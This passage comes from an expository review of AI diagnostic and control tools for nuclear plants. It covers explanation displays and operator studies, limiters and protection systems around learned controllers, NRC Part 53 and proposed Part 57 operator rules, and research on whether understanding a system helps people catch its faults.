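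1. Engineers model each component with equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and use data from the plant to fill in the unknown values.
2. The software puts live sensor readings into each equation. If everything is healthy, the two sides should match.
3. If they don't match, the difference between them, called a residual, means that at least one sensor or piece of equipment in that equation has a fault.
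4. Different faults disturb different sets of residuals, so the software compares the current pattern with the pattern that each possible fault would produce.

For the steam generator, one equation would set the water flowing in minus the steam flowing out equal to the change in stored water. When the feedwater flow meter reads too high, the equation doesn't balance, because the water level isn't rising to match. The software would then list the meter as a possible cause, which the small network could not do.

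Dave and colleagues tested PRO-AID on a loop of molten sodium. Staff at the facility added 10 °C to the reading of thermocouple TC 117. The software waits until it can distinguish a change from noise, so it took about a minute for five residuals to move away from zero. Their pattern matched only a fault in TC 117.

OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the explanation of the diagnosis. It had no information of its own about the facility, so a separate program, the symbolic engine, supplied the links among faults, residuals and sensors. GPT-4 named the right fault and listed the sensors linked to each disturbed residual.

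An operator could use that list to check the diagnosis. TC 117 appears in all five disturbed equations. Three other thermocouples are each missing from one of the five, so a fault in any of them could not explain the whole pattern. However, the flow meter FT 103 also appears in all five, so the list alone does not rule it out. When the researchers asked why GPT-4 had ruled out the other faults, it answered that they would have triggered a different set of residuals. This is correct, but it doesn't help an operator who suspects the flow meter, because GPT-4 did not say which residual would have differed.

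Another, more worrying answer from GPT-4 described the readings of TC 119, a healthy sensor, as "becoming less consistent over time" but concluded that the sensor was working normally. The conclusion was right, but an operator who took the reason seriously might have started to doubt a good instrument. Correct facts from the symbolic engine make GPT-4 less likely to invent things, but they did not ensure that its reasons supported its conclusions.

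Dave and colleagues present these answers as a demonstration and did not test whether they help operators diagnose faults. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) takes a similar approach, using a map of how a system's parts and functions depend on each other. For some questions, diagnostic tools work through the map, and for others the software puts the relevant parts of the map into the language model's prompt. The diagnostic tools seem safer because they leave less of the reasoning to the language model.

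### VIPER: explanations added to trained models

Idaho National Laboratory built VIPER for engineers who diagnose equipment problems, starting with the circulating water pumps at the Salem plant. VIPER uses trained models, so its developers had to add explanations afterwards. *Demonstration and Evaluation of Explainable and Trustworthy Predictive Technology for Condition-based Maintenance* (Walker, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool and two studies of its users.

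A neural network, a random forest (a large set of decision trees) and a support vector model each diagnose the pumps and give a confidence score. The majority diagnosis wins. In four test cases, the majority was right three times. In the other case, the neural network correctly diagnosed waterbox fouling, but the other two models outvoted it. The model with the highest confidence score was right in all four cases, but four cases are too few to show that choosing by confidence works better than majority vote.

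Disagreement among the models at least gives an engineer a reason to investigate. In one test, two models diagnosed a fault in the pump's diffuser and the third diagnosed fouling. VIPER's LIME bars showed that the random forest relied mostly on a bearing temperature between about 91 and 108 °F. A separate plot of past records showed that earlier diffuser faults fell in that range, and the diffuser was the problem. The plot helped because it let an engineer check the model's explanation against the plant's own history, which is evidence from outside the model. Diffuser faults are rare, though, so that history contains very few of them.

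VIPER also checks whether the current readings resemble the training data. It classed all four test cases as unfamiliar, including those that every model diagnosed correctly. If the warning appeared every time, engineers would soon learn to ignore it. Walker and colleagues suspect the check may fit its training data too closely.

The tool's help tab uses language models to answer questions, which added their own mistakes. When the researchers supplied documents about circulating water, the language model correctly explained what a "CWS" is. When they deliberately supplied documents about something else with the same initials, it described a criticality warning system, which detects accidental chain reactions. A model that reads images described most of VIPER's main screen well, but it also described a panel that wasn't there and expanded "DT" (differential temperature) as "Decision Tree".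 On another screen it called the same quantity "Digital Thermometer". An engineer who knows the plant would probably recognize these errors, but a new employee might not.

In another test, the researchers asked whether staff had to report a fish caught in the racks that keep debris out of the pumps. The language model's answer, based on work orders from 2010, was that Atlantic sturgeon were not endangered, so there was nothing to report. The answer included a warning that its information ended in 2011 and that the rules might have changed. It matched its sources but was out of date, because the US government listed sturgeon in the Delaware River, where Salem is located, as endangered in 2012.

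VIPER's color coding would not catch this kind of error. The help tab shades a sentence green if the reference documents support it and yellow if they are neutral. A sentence that contradicts the documents gets no shading, so the statements that most need a warning look like ordinary text. The shading is also imperfect, since in a test on general maintenance questions, people disagreed with nearly a quarter of the statements the automatic checker had marked as supported. Yamani and colleagues, who discussed chat interfaces for plant data, are running experiments on how color coding affects users' behavior, trust and eye movements.

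### What VIPER's users said

For their first study, Walker and colleagues showed VIPER to staff at an exhibition held by the plant's owner. Visitors watched a two-to-five-minute demonstration, and up to 24 answered each question. At least three control room operators reviewed the tool. In 17 of 22 comments, visitors said that nothing on the screen was unnecessary, and others asked for more, such as vibration readings and the time left before a failure. These responses fit people used to control rooms full of instruments, but the visitors never had to use the tool to find a fault while alarms were sounding.

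The second study had seven participants, all with some experience of maintenance work or maintenance software. They directed a researcher who operated the screen. All but one could identify the current diagnosis. Six participants rated the tool's ease of use, giving it an average of 5.2 out of 7.

Most of the seven participants said they used the table of contribution scores to verify the diagnosis. The designers intended this, but the scores can't verify a diagnosis because they only show which readings led the model to its answer. The answer may still be wrong, as with the failed flow meter. Participants found VIPER fairly clear, but the study did not measure how often they accepted a wrong diagnosis, so it doesn't show that VIPER made them more accurate.

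### Presenting a diagnosis in a useful order

Cho and Lee, at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea, started from the operator's work instead of the model's output. When an alarm sounds, operators notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and decide which abnormal operating procedure to enter. Cho and Lee listed the mistakes operators can make at each step, such as trusting a faulty sensor or misjudging the time available, and chose information to prevent each one.

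The display shows the most likely diagnosis and its procedure number in a yellow panel, which operators can select to see other possible diagnoses. Next to the panel is the time the crew has before the reactor trips. A diagram of the plant colors each system red, orange or yellow according to how much it contributed to the diagnosis. A table shows which of the procedure's entry conditions the plant currently meets, and operators can select any item to see live values and trends.

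The table of entry conditions may be the most useful part. Operators already know these conditions from their training and can check them against the panel without understanding the AI. If the diagnosis points to a procedure but the plant meets only one of that procedure's four conditions, operators can easily see the mismatch.

Two other design choices could cause trouble. A busy operator may never select the yellow panel, and would then see only one of the several diagnoses the model had considered. Warnings about faulty instruments appear only when the software finds a fault, so an empty space could mean that the instruments are healthy or that the software missed a fault. Cho and Lee plan to connect the display to a plant simulator and evaluate it with operators, which should show whether these concerns matter in practice.

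### Experiments with licensed operators

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) provides the most relevant evidence about control rooms. It reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator. In the first two, displays showed the activity of interlocks, controllers, protections and automatic programs in individual parts of the plant, and crews seemed to perform better with this information. In the third, software carried out the steps of procedures and dedicated displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not appear.

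A learned feedwater controller resembles the automation in the first two experiments, because it does one job in one part of the plant. A system that works through a procedure is closer to the automation in the third, and Skraaning and Jamieson caution against assuming that transparency will help there. Even for the feedwater controller, the evidence is indirect, because a display can show exactly why an interlock acted, while a display for a neural network would have to use something like contribution scores.

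Some failures may also not show up on an accurate display. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists cases in which automation hides a fault by compensating for it, or works as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for. For example, a display could correctly read "holding level at target" while the controller opened the feedwater valve a little further every hour to compensate for a leak. Researchers at Halden planned to study such failures by testing operators one at a time on a simulated small reactor, and to look for ways to help the operators.

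### Experiments with other people

Researchers have tested transparency far more often in military settings. The leading framework there, Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency, calls for displays that show a system's goals, reasoning and predicted outcomes. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments on it and found weak support. Showing people more information only sometimes improved their performance, and any effects on their situation awareness were small. Teams had also built the displays differently, so it was hard to tell what the experiments had tested.

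Results elsewhere are mixed too. Bond, a human factors researcher, compared low, medium and high transparency and found no change in performance or awareness, but participants became overwhelmed as transparency increased. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but letting them choose how much to see brought no further improvement. This is weak evidence against displays that require operators to request details.

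Two control room experiments tested decision support as a whole on people who were not licensed operators. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) studied 47 people running a simulated formaldehyde plant, some of whom had an AI system that detected problems and recommended what to do. In the situations tested, the system helped with decisions, reduced perceived workload and increased awareness. The paper also cites an experiment in which 32 graduate students, with backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators, used a tool to identify the right abnormal procedure. They made 25 percent fewer errors and took 25 percent less time.

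These results are encouraging for decision support, but they provide little evidence about the effect of explanations. People with good advice should do better than people without it, even if nobody explains the advice. To test explanations, an experiment has to give everyone the same advice and vary only the explanation.

Srivastava and colleagues did this online. Participants played a spacecraft commander who had to decide whether to land a probe on Mars. They made an initial decision, saw a recommendation from an "AI Mission Computer", which was actually a fixed script, and then made a final decision. Some participants first saw the background conditions, including the weather, satellite positions and entry angle, and some of that group also had to answer questions about them. Others saw only charts of the proposed landing.

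The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 90 people each time. In the first run the AI was always right. In the second it was right 60 percent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions, but nobody told the participants about this pattern. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen the background conditions were significantly less likely to end up agreeing with it, though they still did so around 40 percent of the time. Making people rate each landing chart as good, bad or "maybe" had no significant effect.

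The result supports showing operators the state of the plant before the AI's advice, which is close to what a good crew does anyway. It applies somewhat less well to a plant, because the AI failed in bad weather and the extra screens showed the weather, while an operator would not always have the relevant clue on the screen. The participants also had no time limit, and they reported more effort and mental demand when they had more to look at.

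*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether seeing a model's workings helps people notice its mistakes. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated each price, and others saw only the result. Participants who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

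A licensed operator may react differently from a member of the public pricing apartments. To study how far results from novices carry over to control rooms, the NRC ran three large experiments with novices on common control room tasks, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. It reports that the operators' results supported the earlier findings. This makes experiments with students more credible for basic tasks, such as reading and monitoring instruments, but it does not show that novices judge an AI's explanation as an expert would, since an expert can compare it with years of plant knowledge.

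### Trust without accuracy

The main objection to explanations is that they can make people more comfortable with a model without making them better at catching its errors, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' result supports this. Yamani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that a system's transparency, reputation and apparent personality influence trust in AI, as does its performance. A well-written explanation could therefore raise an operator's trust in a diagnosis without making the diagnosis more accurate.

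The explanation may also misdescribe what the model did. LIME's formula can match the model poorly, and GPT-4's account of a healthy sensor did not support its conclusion. An operator may therefore be reassured by a good reason that played no part in the diagnosis.

Supporters of this approach can fairly point out that with tools such as PRO-AID, operators can skip GPT-4's commentary and look at the list of disturbed equations on which the diagnosis is actually based. This argument doesn't apply to neural networks, because their explanations are always calculated separately from the diagnosis.

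A broader reply is that displays can show evidence instead of arguments. VIPER's plot of past records, UNIST's table of entry conditions and the Mars weather all let people judge the answer without knowing how the model reached it. This approach has limited experimental support so far, but it avoids much of the objection because the evidence can contradict the AI's answer as well as support it. Contribution scores and written reasons start from the AI's answer and explain how the model reached it, so they are more useful for diagnosing an error than for noticing one.

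Utilities could settle much of the argument about a particular display by testing it with some wrong diagnoses. Half the crews would see each diagnosis with its explanation and half without it, and researchers would count how often each group accepted wrong diagnoses and rejected right ones. Questionnaires about trust and clarity can't replace this test, because a display that made crews accept every diagnosis might score very well on both.

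### What operators still need to know to read the display

Even a good display replaces some of what operators must learn with new things to learn. Walker and colleagues describe interpreting and verifying machine-learning recommendations as a new analytical skill that nuclear plants do not currently practice and would have to train people in.

Operators need to know what each part of the display measures. Contribution scores, for example, show influence, not correctness. In VIPER, the bars can be compared within one model but not between models, so it means nothing if the neural network has a longer bar than the random forest. Operators also need to know what a blank space or an unshaded sentence means, because people naturally take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong.

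Operators need to know which instruments or documents the diagnosis and each item on the display come from. They also need a way to tell whether the display is still updating, as they do for the plant's conventional screens.

Most of all, operators need plant knowledge. The display for the failed flow meter could accurately show the diagnosis, the confidence, the contribution of each sensor and a graph of the steady water level, but the operator would still have to know that a valve stuck open makes the level rise.

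## Designing the plant so that operators need not understand the AI

Even with a good display, operators will sometimes accept a wrong diagnosis or be looking elsewhere when a controller makes a mistake. The fourth view is that simpler equipment and physical limits around the AI should keep the plant safe anyway.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether people can use AI safely even if the AI itself is not safe, a question R. Winther posed in 2025. Bye, a researcher at Halden in Norway, thinks they sometimes can, and gives the example of a machine-learning controller for a tank's level in the chemical industry. Its developers could not use a PID controller, the standard type that corrects an error according to its size, duration and rate of change. Once trained, the machine-learning controller worked perfectly.

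Before allowing such a controller in a nuclear plant, a regulator would want to know what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Bye addresses the first two questions by confining the controller and testing it. A confined controller has only a few inputs and outputs; it might read the level and two flows and move one valve, with no connection to anything else. This limits the harm it can do and leaves fewer combinations to test. Backup safety systems deal with the consequences.

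With this arrangement, a utility can base its safety case on the conventional systems and claim very little for the AI. The Purdue test worked similarly, because the reactor's own safety systems could override the learned controller. Bye does not think safety systems are ready for AI, since the industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment in them.

### A limiter on a feedwater controller

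Suppose a learned controller positions the steam generator's feedwater valve. At full power the valve needs to be 50 percent open, so that the water coming in matches the steam going out, and the level stays at 50 percent. Every 10 points of extra opening raise the level by 2 points a minute, and every 10 points too few lower it at the same rate. (A real steam generator is less tidy.)

The AI's commands pass through a limiter, a simple device that keeps the valve between 40 and 60 percent open whatever the AI requests. A separate protection system with its own level sensors trips the reactor if the level falls to 20 percent or rises to 80.

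| Situation | Correct opening | AI's command | Opening after the limiter | Time until a trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's output jumps to maximum | 50% | 100% | 60% | 15 minutes, or 3 without the limiter |
| AI is slightly wrong | 50% | 55% | 55% | 30 minutes, with or without the limiter |
| Power drops to 40 percent and the AI responds correctly | 20% | 20% | 40% | 7.5 minutes, or no trip without the limiter |

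The limiter is most useful against large errors. If the AI's output jumps to maximum for only 30 seconds, the level rises by 1 point instead of 5, and the crew may not notice. If the error continues, the level still reaches the trip point, but the crew has 15 minutes to switch the valve to manual.

The limiter does not block a wrong command inside the permitted range. At 55 percent the valve looks normal, and the first sign of trouble is a slowly rising level. If nobody intervenes, the protection system eventually trips the reactor. The fuel is safe, but the plant stops generating power because of a 5-point error.

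In the last case, the limiter itself causes the trip by blocking a correct command. Engineers could avoid this by making the limits vary with the plant's power, allowing the valve to be up to 10 percentage points above or below the opening required for the measured steam flow. At 40 percent power, the valve could then be between 10 and 30 percent open.

But the limiter would then depend on the steam flow meter. Suppose the reactor is at full power and the meter fails, showing 60 percent of the true flow. The permitted range drops to between 20 and 40 percent. If the AI uses the same meter and commands 30 percent, the limiter passes the command, and the level reaches the low trip point in 7.5 minutes. Even if the AI did not use the meter and correctly commanded 50 percent, the limiter would cut the opening to 40 percent. A limiter should therefore use different instruments from the AI where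 possible, and the protection system should use different instruments from both.

Engineers could also have a conventional controller take over whenever the level leaves the 40 to 60 percent range. In the 55 percent case, it would take over after 10 minutes and prevent the trip. This works only if a conventional controller can control the process. In Bye's chemical example, the developers used machine learning because a standard controller was inadequate, so the only fallbacks might be a person or a shutdown.

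### How much the protection system can cover

In all of these cases, the protection system responds to the water level, whatever caused it to change. The trip works even if nobody predicts the AI's mistake or understands it afterwards. However, the AI's error rate still matters.

Suppose the AI drives the level to a trip point once in ten years, and the protection system fails to act one time in 100,000. Both would fail together about once in a million years. If the AI did this every month, with the same protection system, they would fail together about once in 8,300 years. A utility would need an upper limit on how often the AI errs, but the regulators warn that nobody can yet quantify this. A cautious designer would have to assume a high rate, or collect enough experience with the controller to justify a lower one.

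The calculation also assumes that the AI and the protection system fail independently. A shared sensor, power supply or network connection could disable both. Bye asks what criteria would show that a system is confined, and whether it might share causes of failure that nobody has thought of. The trip at Hatch came from a link the engineer hadn't known about.

Confinement also suits some kinds of AI better than others. Bye says developers can to some extent confirm that a machine-learning algorithm gives the same output for the same input, and so treat it much like ordinary software. Language models, however, can invent things. An accuracy of 94 percent might be good enough for some uses, but Bye says nuclear process control requires failure rates of around one in a million.

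Operators still need training if the plant has a limiter, but a limiter is easier to learn than the AI. They would need to know its range, which instruments it uses and how to tell when it is active. If the valve sits at exactly 60 percent, for instance, the limiter is probably holding back a bad command. Operators already have this kind of knowledge about interlocks.

Limiters are less effective for advisory tools, because a diagnostic aid affects the plant through the operator. A wrong diagnosis could lead a crew to cut back emergency cooling, as happened at Three Mile Island, and a limit on the AI's outputs would prevent this only if it excluded that diagnosis. Designers would instead have to protect the cooling system from the crew's error.

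The same applies to tools first used outside the control room. Bye sees no regulatory concern when engineers use a language model to search past events, but says that if someone then uses it to give operators live advice, it should be treated like any other advisory system in the control room.

### Plants that don't depend on their operators

Some reactor designs go further and rely on physics to protect the fuel. In many reactors, the chain reaction slows down as the fuel gets hotter. If the core is also small enough, the remaining heat can escape through the reactor vessel to the surrounding air or ground without pumps. A bad command from an AI might then make the reactor hotter for a while and stop it producing useful power, but would not damage the fuel. This depends on the design, and someone must show that it holds for the worst command the AI could give.

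US rules now have a category for plants that can stay safe without their operators. Part 53, a set of NRC regulations that companies can choose for new reactors, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026). Today's reactors stay under the older rules. eCFR's *§ 53.725 General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides Part 53 plants into two classes. A plant is a self-reliant-mitigation facility if its safety case does not rely on human action to mitigate events. Any other plant is an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility and needs individually licensed operators and senior operators.

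The NRC decides which class a plant belongs to when it approves the plant's operating license. To count as self-reliant, a design must pass all five parts of a test in eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*:

1. The plant meets the safety performance criteria, which include limits on radiation doses, without crediting human action to mitigate events.
2. A probabilistic risk assessment or another systematic study of risk shows that the plant can handle the analyzed events acceptably without human action.
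3. The analysis that divides functions between people and machines shows that no safety function relies on a credited human action.
4. The plant responds to events using only features that credible human errors cannot disable, and that do not credibly need manual operation when equipment fails.
5. No important human action is needed for adequate defense in depth, meaning several layers of protection that don't all depend on one feature.

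The fourth part would address the problem at Three Mile Island, because a plant would fail the test if its crew could credibly turn off the cooling it needed. It would also protect the plant if an operator followed bad advice from an AI.

None of the test's five parts mentions AI. Section 53.725 defines automation as any device or system that partially or fully accomplishes a function or task, so both a thermostat and a neural network count. On a literal reading, a company might pass much of the test by giving the operator's safety tasks to an AI. That would replace the plant's dependence on a person with the dependence on AI that supporters of this view want to avoid.

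The NRC seems unlikely to accept that easily. In a public comment on Part 53, Tom Gurdziel suggested adding "digital software/controls" to the ways of meeting the fourth part, which are inherent characteristics and engineered protections against human failures. The NRC (2026) refused because it wanted "highly robust mechanisms" against human errors. Elsewhere in its response to comments, the agency says that applicants may use automation, inherent characteristics or another method to meet the criteria. Software is therefore allowed, but a company would have to show that it was robust, which would be difficult for a trained model.

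### What the operators of such a plant must know

A self-reliant plant has generally licensed reactor operators. They qualify through the plant's approved program and do not apply to the NRC individually, because the regulation itself licenses everyone who meets its conditions. Like senior operators at other plants, they can handle the controls and direct others who do.

CustomsMobile's *§ 53.805 Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* lists what they must be qualified to do safely and competently:

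- perform administrative tasks, comply with the technical specifications and decide whether equipment is operable, meaning able to do its required job;
- carry out maintenance and configuration controls, which keep track of how the plant's equipment is set up;
- comply with limits on radioactive releases;
- understand plant operating data, including reactor parameters, and evaluate emergency conditions;
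- shut the reactor down from any location where they may need to;
- dispatch and direct operations and maintenance staff;
- carry out their part of the emergency plan;
- notify local, state, tribal and federal authorities when required.

Much of what today's license examination covers about control systems has no direct equivalent in this list.

| Examination topic at today's plants | Closest qualification in § 53.805 | What the plant's own task analysis must settle |
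|---|---|---|
| Design and components of control systems | None | Whether operators need to know any of it |
| Instruments and signals | Understanding plant operating data | Where the data come from and how they can mislead |
| Interlocks | Complying with technical specifications | What each interlock blocks or forces |
| Failure modes | Deciding whether equipment is operable | How each system fails and what the failure looks like |
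| Automatic features | None | What the automation should be doing |
| Manual features | Shutting the reactor down | Which other controls operators must be able to use |

These operators may still have to learn a good deal about control systems. Section 53.805 requires them to be qualified in the eight listed items and in whatever the plant's systems approach to training identifies. If part of the job is to supervise a learned feedwater controller and take over from it, the task analysis should include that work and the training should cover it. Operators who only watch the reactor's temperature and shut the reactor down when it gets too hot may need to know little about the AI beyond where it is in the plant.

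The NRC explains that Part 53 has no fixed list of examination topics because it wants each plant to determine what its operators need to know, based on the plant's design and risks. This applies to both classes of plant, so a Part 53 plant that does depend on its operators could also have a different list from the one in Part 55, although the NRC must approve its examination program. A topic's absence from § 53.805 is therefore only weak evidence that the NRC considers it unnecessary.

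### Training and examinations

The company running a self-reliant plant has considerable freedom over its training, but the NRC must approve its training and examination programs before the company uses them. eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* sets out the requirements.

The initial examination tests a representative sample of the knowledge, skills and abilities that the job requires. Trainees must also handle the controls of the plant or a suitable simulator. The company proposes how often to repeat the examination, while individually licensed operators at other Part 53 plants must take a full examination at least every 24 months. Anyone who fails or misses an examination must stop working as an operator until they complete any necessary retraining and pass. The NRC must have the opportunity to attend, but it does not approve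 each examination in advance.

The simulator must meet much the same requirements as under Part 55. The company must correct any discrepancies promptly or show that they do no harm. The NRC insisted on the word "promptly" because operators who learn the wrong plant behavior might respond badly in a real event, a problem already seen at River Bend.

The company must also revise the training to reflect changes to the plant and its procedures. Retraining an AI controller would presumably count as such a change, at least if it altered the controller's behavior in ways that affected the job, though the rule doesn't say so explicitly.

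### Arguments over Part 53

The NRC received 152 submissions on the proposed rule. Much of the industry's criticism of the operator requirements was that they were still too demanding.

The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to remove the list of qualifications in § 53.805, arguing that the systems approach to training should already identify what operators need. The NRC kept the list as additional requirements. Another commenter argued that simulator requirements were excessive for people with no safety functions. The NRC kept those too. It also kept its approval of the training program, which it said was needed to ensure uniform conditions for licensing operators.

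The institute also doubted that the new class of operator would save much work. The NRC replied that these operators do not have to apply for licenses, renew them or meet NRC medical requirements, and cited an estimate that a facility using them would save about $2 million.

A more important disagreement was over how long a plant must be able to go without operator action to qualify. The institute suggested a set period, and mentioned both 72 hours and seven days. The NRC refused to set one and instead requires a plant to reach a defined end state without credited human action, however long that takes. The NRC's test is better for a plant with an AI component because, under a 72-hour limit, the crew might have to take over on the fourth day of an accident and would then need to know what the automation had been doing.

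The NRC relaxed the fifth part of the test after a commenter pointed out that the proposed wording seemed to require every layer of defense in depth to work without people. The agency agreed that this was unnecessary. Under the new wording, operators may provide extra protection as long as the plant doesn't need it.

Hybrid Power Technologies, a reactor company, complained that the rule focused too much on operators and ignored how automated future reactors would be. The NRC replied that what matters is whether safe operation relies on the operator, "not how autonomous the facility is". A highly automated plant could therefore still need fully licensed operators if they had to keep it safe when the automation failed.

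By contrast, New York's state energy research agency opposed the new class of operator and wanted licenses and medical standards similar to those for other nuclear operators. The NRC replied that generally licensed reactor operators do hold a license, and that their minimal effect on safety justifies less oversight. That is reasonable if the NRC has classified the plant correctly. But if the safety analysis has missed an event in which operators' actions affect safety, the plant will depend on operators who have had less oversight.

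Operators must be able to shut the reactor down even at a self-reliant plant. One commenter pointed out that the proposed rule stated this requirement clearly only for self-reliant plants, and the NRC extended it to the others. Another commenter described unlicensed people choosing operating "states" for a reactor and leaving the automation to carry them out. The NRC said this might be permissible if those people didn't handle the controls themselves and a licensed operator monitored the plant during any action that might affect reactivity.

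### Remote and autonomous microreactors

The NRC has proposed going further for very small reactors with Part 57, which would cover microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. Canary Media's *Top US nuclear regulator is rewriting its rules* describes a microreactor as producing 20 megawatts of electricity or less, about a sixtieth of an AP1000's output. No commercial microreactor was operating anywhere when the article appeared.

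To meet the entry criteria, a design would have to limit the radiation dose under accident conditions to 1 rem, roughly what an American receives from natural sources in three years, and the reactor could contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, plutonium and thorium combined.

NRC's *Proposed Part 57* would let applicants include equipment and programs for operating a reactor remotely or autonomously. Staffing and qualification requirements would reflect the smaller role that operators might have. If operator action was not critical to safety, companies could also propose their own fitness-for-duty programs, which cover matters such as drug use and fatigue. Power Magazine reports that one licensed operator might be able to oversee a whole fleet.

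Part 57 relies heavily on limiting the consequences of an accident. The NRC could concentrate on the worst accident an applicant can postulate instead of working through many possible events. If even that accident releases little radiation, it matters much less why the AI made a mistake. Bye reasons similarly that full autonomy might be acceptable for a nuclear battery in a satellite or a remote underground plant, but expects ordinary industrial plants to keep some human oversight.

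If a fleet of twenty reactors uses the same learned controller, all of them share its mistakes, a problem that an analysis of one reactor might not reveal. A disturbance on the electrical grid could push all twenty outside the controller's training range at once, leaving a single operator to deal with them all. Even if each reactor shut down safely, the communities or military bases that depended on them would lose power at the same time.

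In *Comments of Attorneys General* (2026), the attorneys general of nine states and the District of Columbia object that many of the designs are largely untested. They also object that applicants could choose their own definitions, design standards and quality assurance programs, which would leave few objective benchmarks for judging a design. For AI, this could mean that two companies apply quite different standards to the limits around similar controllers. The attorneys general want the NRC to set explicit technical requirements for each type of design, and to slow down if it lacks the expertise to do so.

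When the NRC (2026) announced the proposal in April, it emphasized speed and cost, projecting that licensing might take 6 to 12 months and that the rule would save the agency and industry between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group, is more sympathetic to the approach than the attorneys general, but its *Part 57* lists the assumptions behind remote and autonomous operation among the factors that will determine whether the rule works.

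Those assumptions could still change. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* notes that the NRC asked specific questions about remote and autonomous operation and set a comment deadline of June 15, 2026. Part 57 was not final by late October. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) describes a different rule, on test data from government reactor projects, as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order that also led to Part 57. Part 57 does not appear to have been finalized in November either.

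### When the designers are wrong

Limiters, protection systems and the Part 53 test all depend on designers having considered the right events. In a comment on Part 53, Romney Duffey asked how anyone could determine an acceptable level of redundancy when risk assessments have limited capabilities and their scenarios are incomplete. The NRC answered that it would judge each application individually, which does not solve the problem of events missing from the analysis.

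The NRC still requires engineering expertise to be available for situations that training and procedures don't cover. Inherent safety features help in those situations because many of them work regardless of the cause. A reactor that sheds heat through its walls does so whether an AI, a pump or a person caused the problem. But earthquakes, construction errors or blocked air passages might affect those features.

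Bye doesn't conclude that safeguards make people unnecessary. Some design assumptions will always turn out to be wrong, and Bye cites the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning about trusting technology without considering the people who use it. Engineers may also use AI to design plants, which could build hidden weaknesses into the safeguards. Operators would then have to deal with those weaknesses, and Bye can only hope that they "still have the knowledge and the means".

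Bye therefore wants human oversight of any AI in the control loop, with the operator's role designed in from the start and tested in simulations. Bye also asks, "Can there be human oversight without human insight?" At a plant that shuts itself down and cools itself, an operator may need little insight into the AI to supervise it adequately. At today's large reactors, people still have to remove heat after a trip and respond to failures that the automatic systems don't resolve. Good safeguards at these reactors reduce what operators need to know about an AI component, but operators still need extensive knowledge of the plant.

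## Does understanding a system help people catch its failures?

Bye's question, whether there can be human oversight without human insight, is partly empirical. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s by teaching some people how a system works and others only how to run it, then comparing the results.

Most of these experiments used simulated systems much simpler than a reactor, and participants who had never worked at one. The results also depend on the task. Running a healthy system, fixing a practiced fault and diagnosing a fault nobody has seen seem to call for different knowledge. Unfamiliar faults matter most here, because the best argument for teaching operators how an AI works is that this knowledge would help them with failures nobody has cataloged.

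### Learning how a device works

Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, taught 40 people to make one light flash on a small panel of switches, buttons and lights. Half first learned how the device worked, through a story in which the panel fired the weapons of the starship Enterprise. In the story, power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, and a knob connected one of them to the "phaser bank". These participants had to pass a quiz on the story before going on. The other half learned the operating procedures by rote.

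Both groups then received the same training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In a second experiment, ten new participants, five of whom had learned how the device worked, had to work out the procedures themselves while thinking aloud.

| Measure | Knew how the device worked | Did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn one procedure | 194 seconds | 270 seconds |
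| Correct responses, all tests | 80% | 67% |
| Correct responses after a week | 78% | 71% |
| Shortcuts used after a week, where one existed | 48% | 16% |
| Actions tried per malfunction, first run, no procedures taught | 9.2 | 23.1 |

Understanding how the device worked helped participants on every measure. However, they spent an average of 19 minutes learning this and saved less than 13 minutes of procedure training.

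The benefit also varied from fault to fault. When the secondary accumulator failed, everyone who knew how the device worked responded correctly a week later, compared with 63 percent of the others. But when the phaser bank failed, only two of the 18 people who knew how it worked responded correctly, as did four of the 19 others. The lights showed that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to be further along, but most people tried the other accumulator.

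Understanding the device even made one kind of mistake much more likely, in which people decided that it could not fire and did not press the button to check. This mistake accounted for 28 percent of errors among people who knew how the device worked and 5 percent in the other group.

The second experiment is closer to dealing with an unfamiliar fault. People who didn't know how the device worked found the right procedures by trial and error, and by their last run they were as efficient as the others. Reactor crews cannot try switches until something works, so they need to find the right procedure on the first attempt.

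Kieras's later paper, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, narrowed down which knowledge had helped. People benefited from knowing how the device's parts connect and how power flows through it, because they could work out the procedures from that. Knowing the general principles behind the device was not important. For an AI component, operators would probably benefit from knowing which instruments feed it and what its output controls. A lesson on how neural networks learn would be closer to general principles, so this research gives little reason to expect it to help much.

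### Practiced faults and new ones

*Training Diagnostic Skills for Nuclear Power Plants* (Goodstein, 1986) describes an experiment by Duncan and colleagues that tested trainees on both practiced and new faults in a chemical plant. Before practicing, one group had no instruction. A "theory" group heard a simplified account of the plant's inputs, products, flows and control loops. A "rules" group heard the same account and also practiced using diagnostic rules. One rule was that if the level in a vessel is high and the flow out of it is low, either a pump has failed or a valve has failed closed. If the valves are in the right positions, the pump is the likely cause.

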